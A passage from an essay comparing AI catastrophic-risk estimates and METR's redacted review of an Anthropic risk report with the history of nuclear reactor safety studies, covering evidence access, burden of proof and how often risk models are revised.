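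Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger the study was meant to measure. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it shows.

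Reactor critics had more ways to obtain evidence than critics of AI developers do. UCS used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the internal memoranda about quality assurance, and Ma's dissent over the AP1000 was on the public record. The Act applies to federal agencies, not private companies, so outsiders generally see an AI developer's internal records only if the developer agrees, a court orders it, or an employee leaks them. The Lewis Committee had ties to the people it reviewed, but the subject of its report had no right to delete the evidence.

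Jackson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public sees a model's general structure and main findings, while trusted specialists see the details. They also say that an organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit the same work. In a commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing alarming information it did not have to reveal, assuming it had not left out the worst. Only a reviewer with full access and freedom to publish could make that assumption unnecessary.

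### When the number is alarming

Reactor critics mostly attacked estimates that reassured people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor attack estimates that alarm them. A small chance that the underlying argument is flawed can multiply a tiny estimate many times over, as it did for the AP1000, but it has much less effect on a large one. If a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and there is an even chance that the whole argument is worthless and the true risk is zero, the combined estimate is still 5 percent. To reduce the estimate to a negligible level, a critic would have to show that the argument is almost certainly wrong, not just uncertain.

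The critics also differ on who should bear the burden of proof. UCS and Shrader-Frechette wanted reactor builders to prove that reactors were safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor want those who would restrict AI to prove that it is dangerous. Both sides can cite the same lack of evidence, so it doesn't favor either position. AI companies' own reports are closer to the reactor case, since a developer that wants to keep working has an interest in finding that the risk is low, and METR tests reassuring claims in its reviews.

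A forecast of AI catastrophe is also less clearly defined than a core damage frequency. A PRA describes a particular plant with its pumps, procedures and containment in place, so an engineer can change one of them and recalculate. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that people who forecast extinction seldom state what safety measures they assume. Two people who both answer 5 percent may disagree completely if only one of them expects governments to act.

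AI analysts have far less failure data than Rasmussen's team, which could borrow records from coal and oil power stations. Experience with one AI system may also be a poor guide to the next. When the Lewis Committee reported three years after the Reactor Safety Study, the reactors in the study were still running and the committee's advice still applied to them. METR's November review, by contrast, covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, nearly four months earlier, and the company's capabilities were improving at about twice their former rate.

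Experts at the 2026 workshop thought analysts should revise a model whenever important evidence changes, for example when a company releases a much more capable system or someone documents a new kind of attack. They doubted that the field had the money and people to revise models that often.
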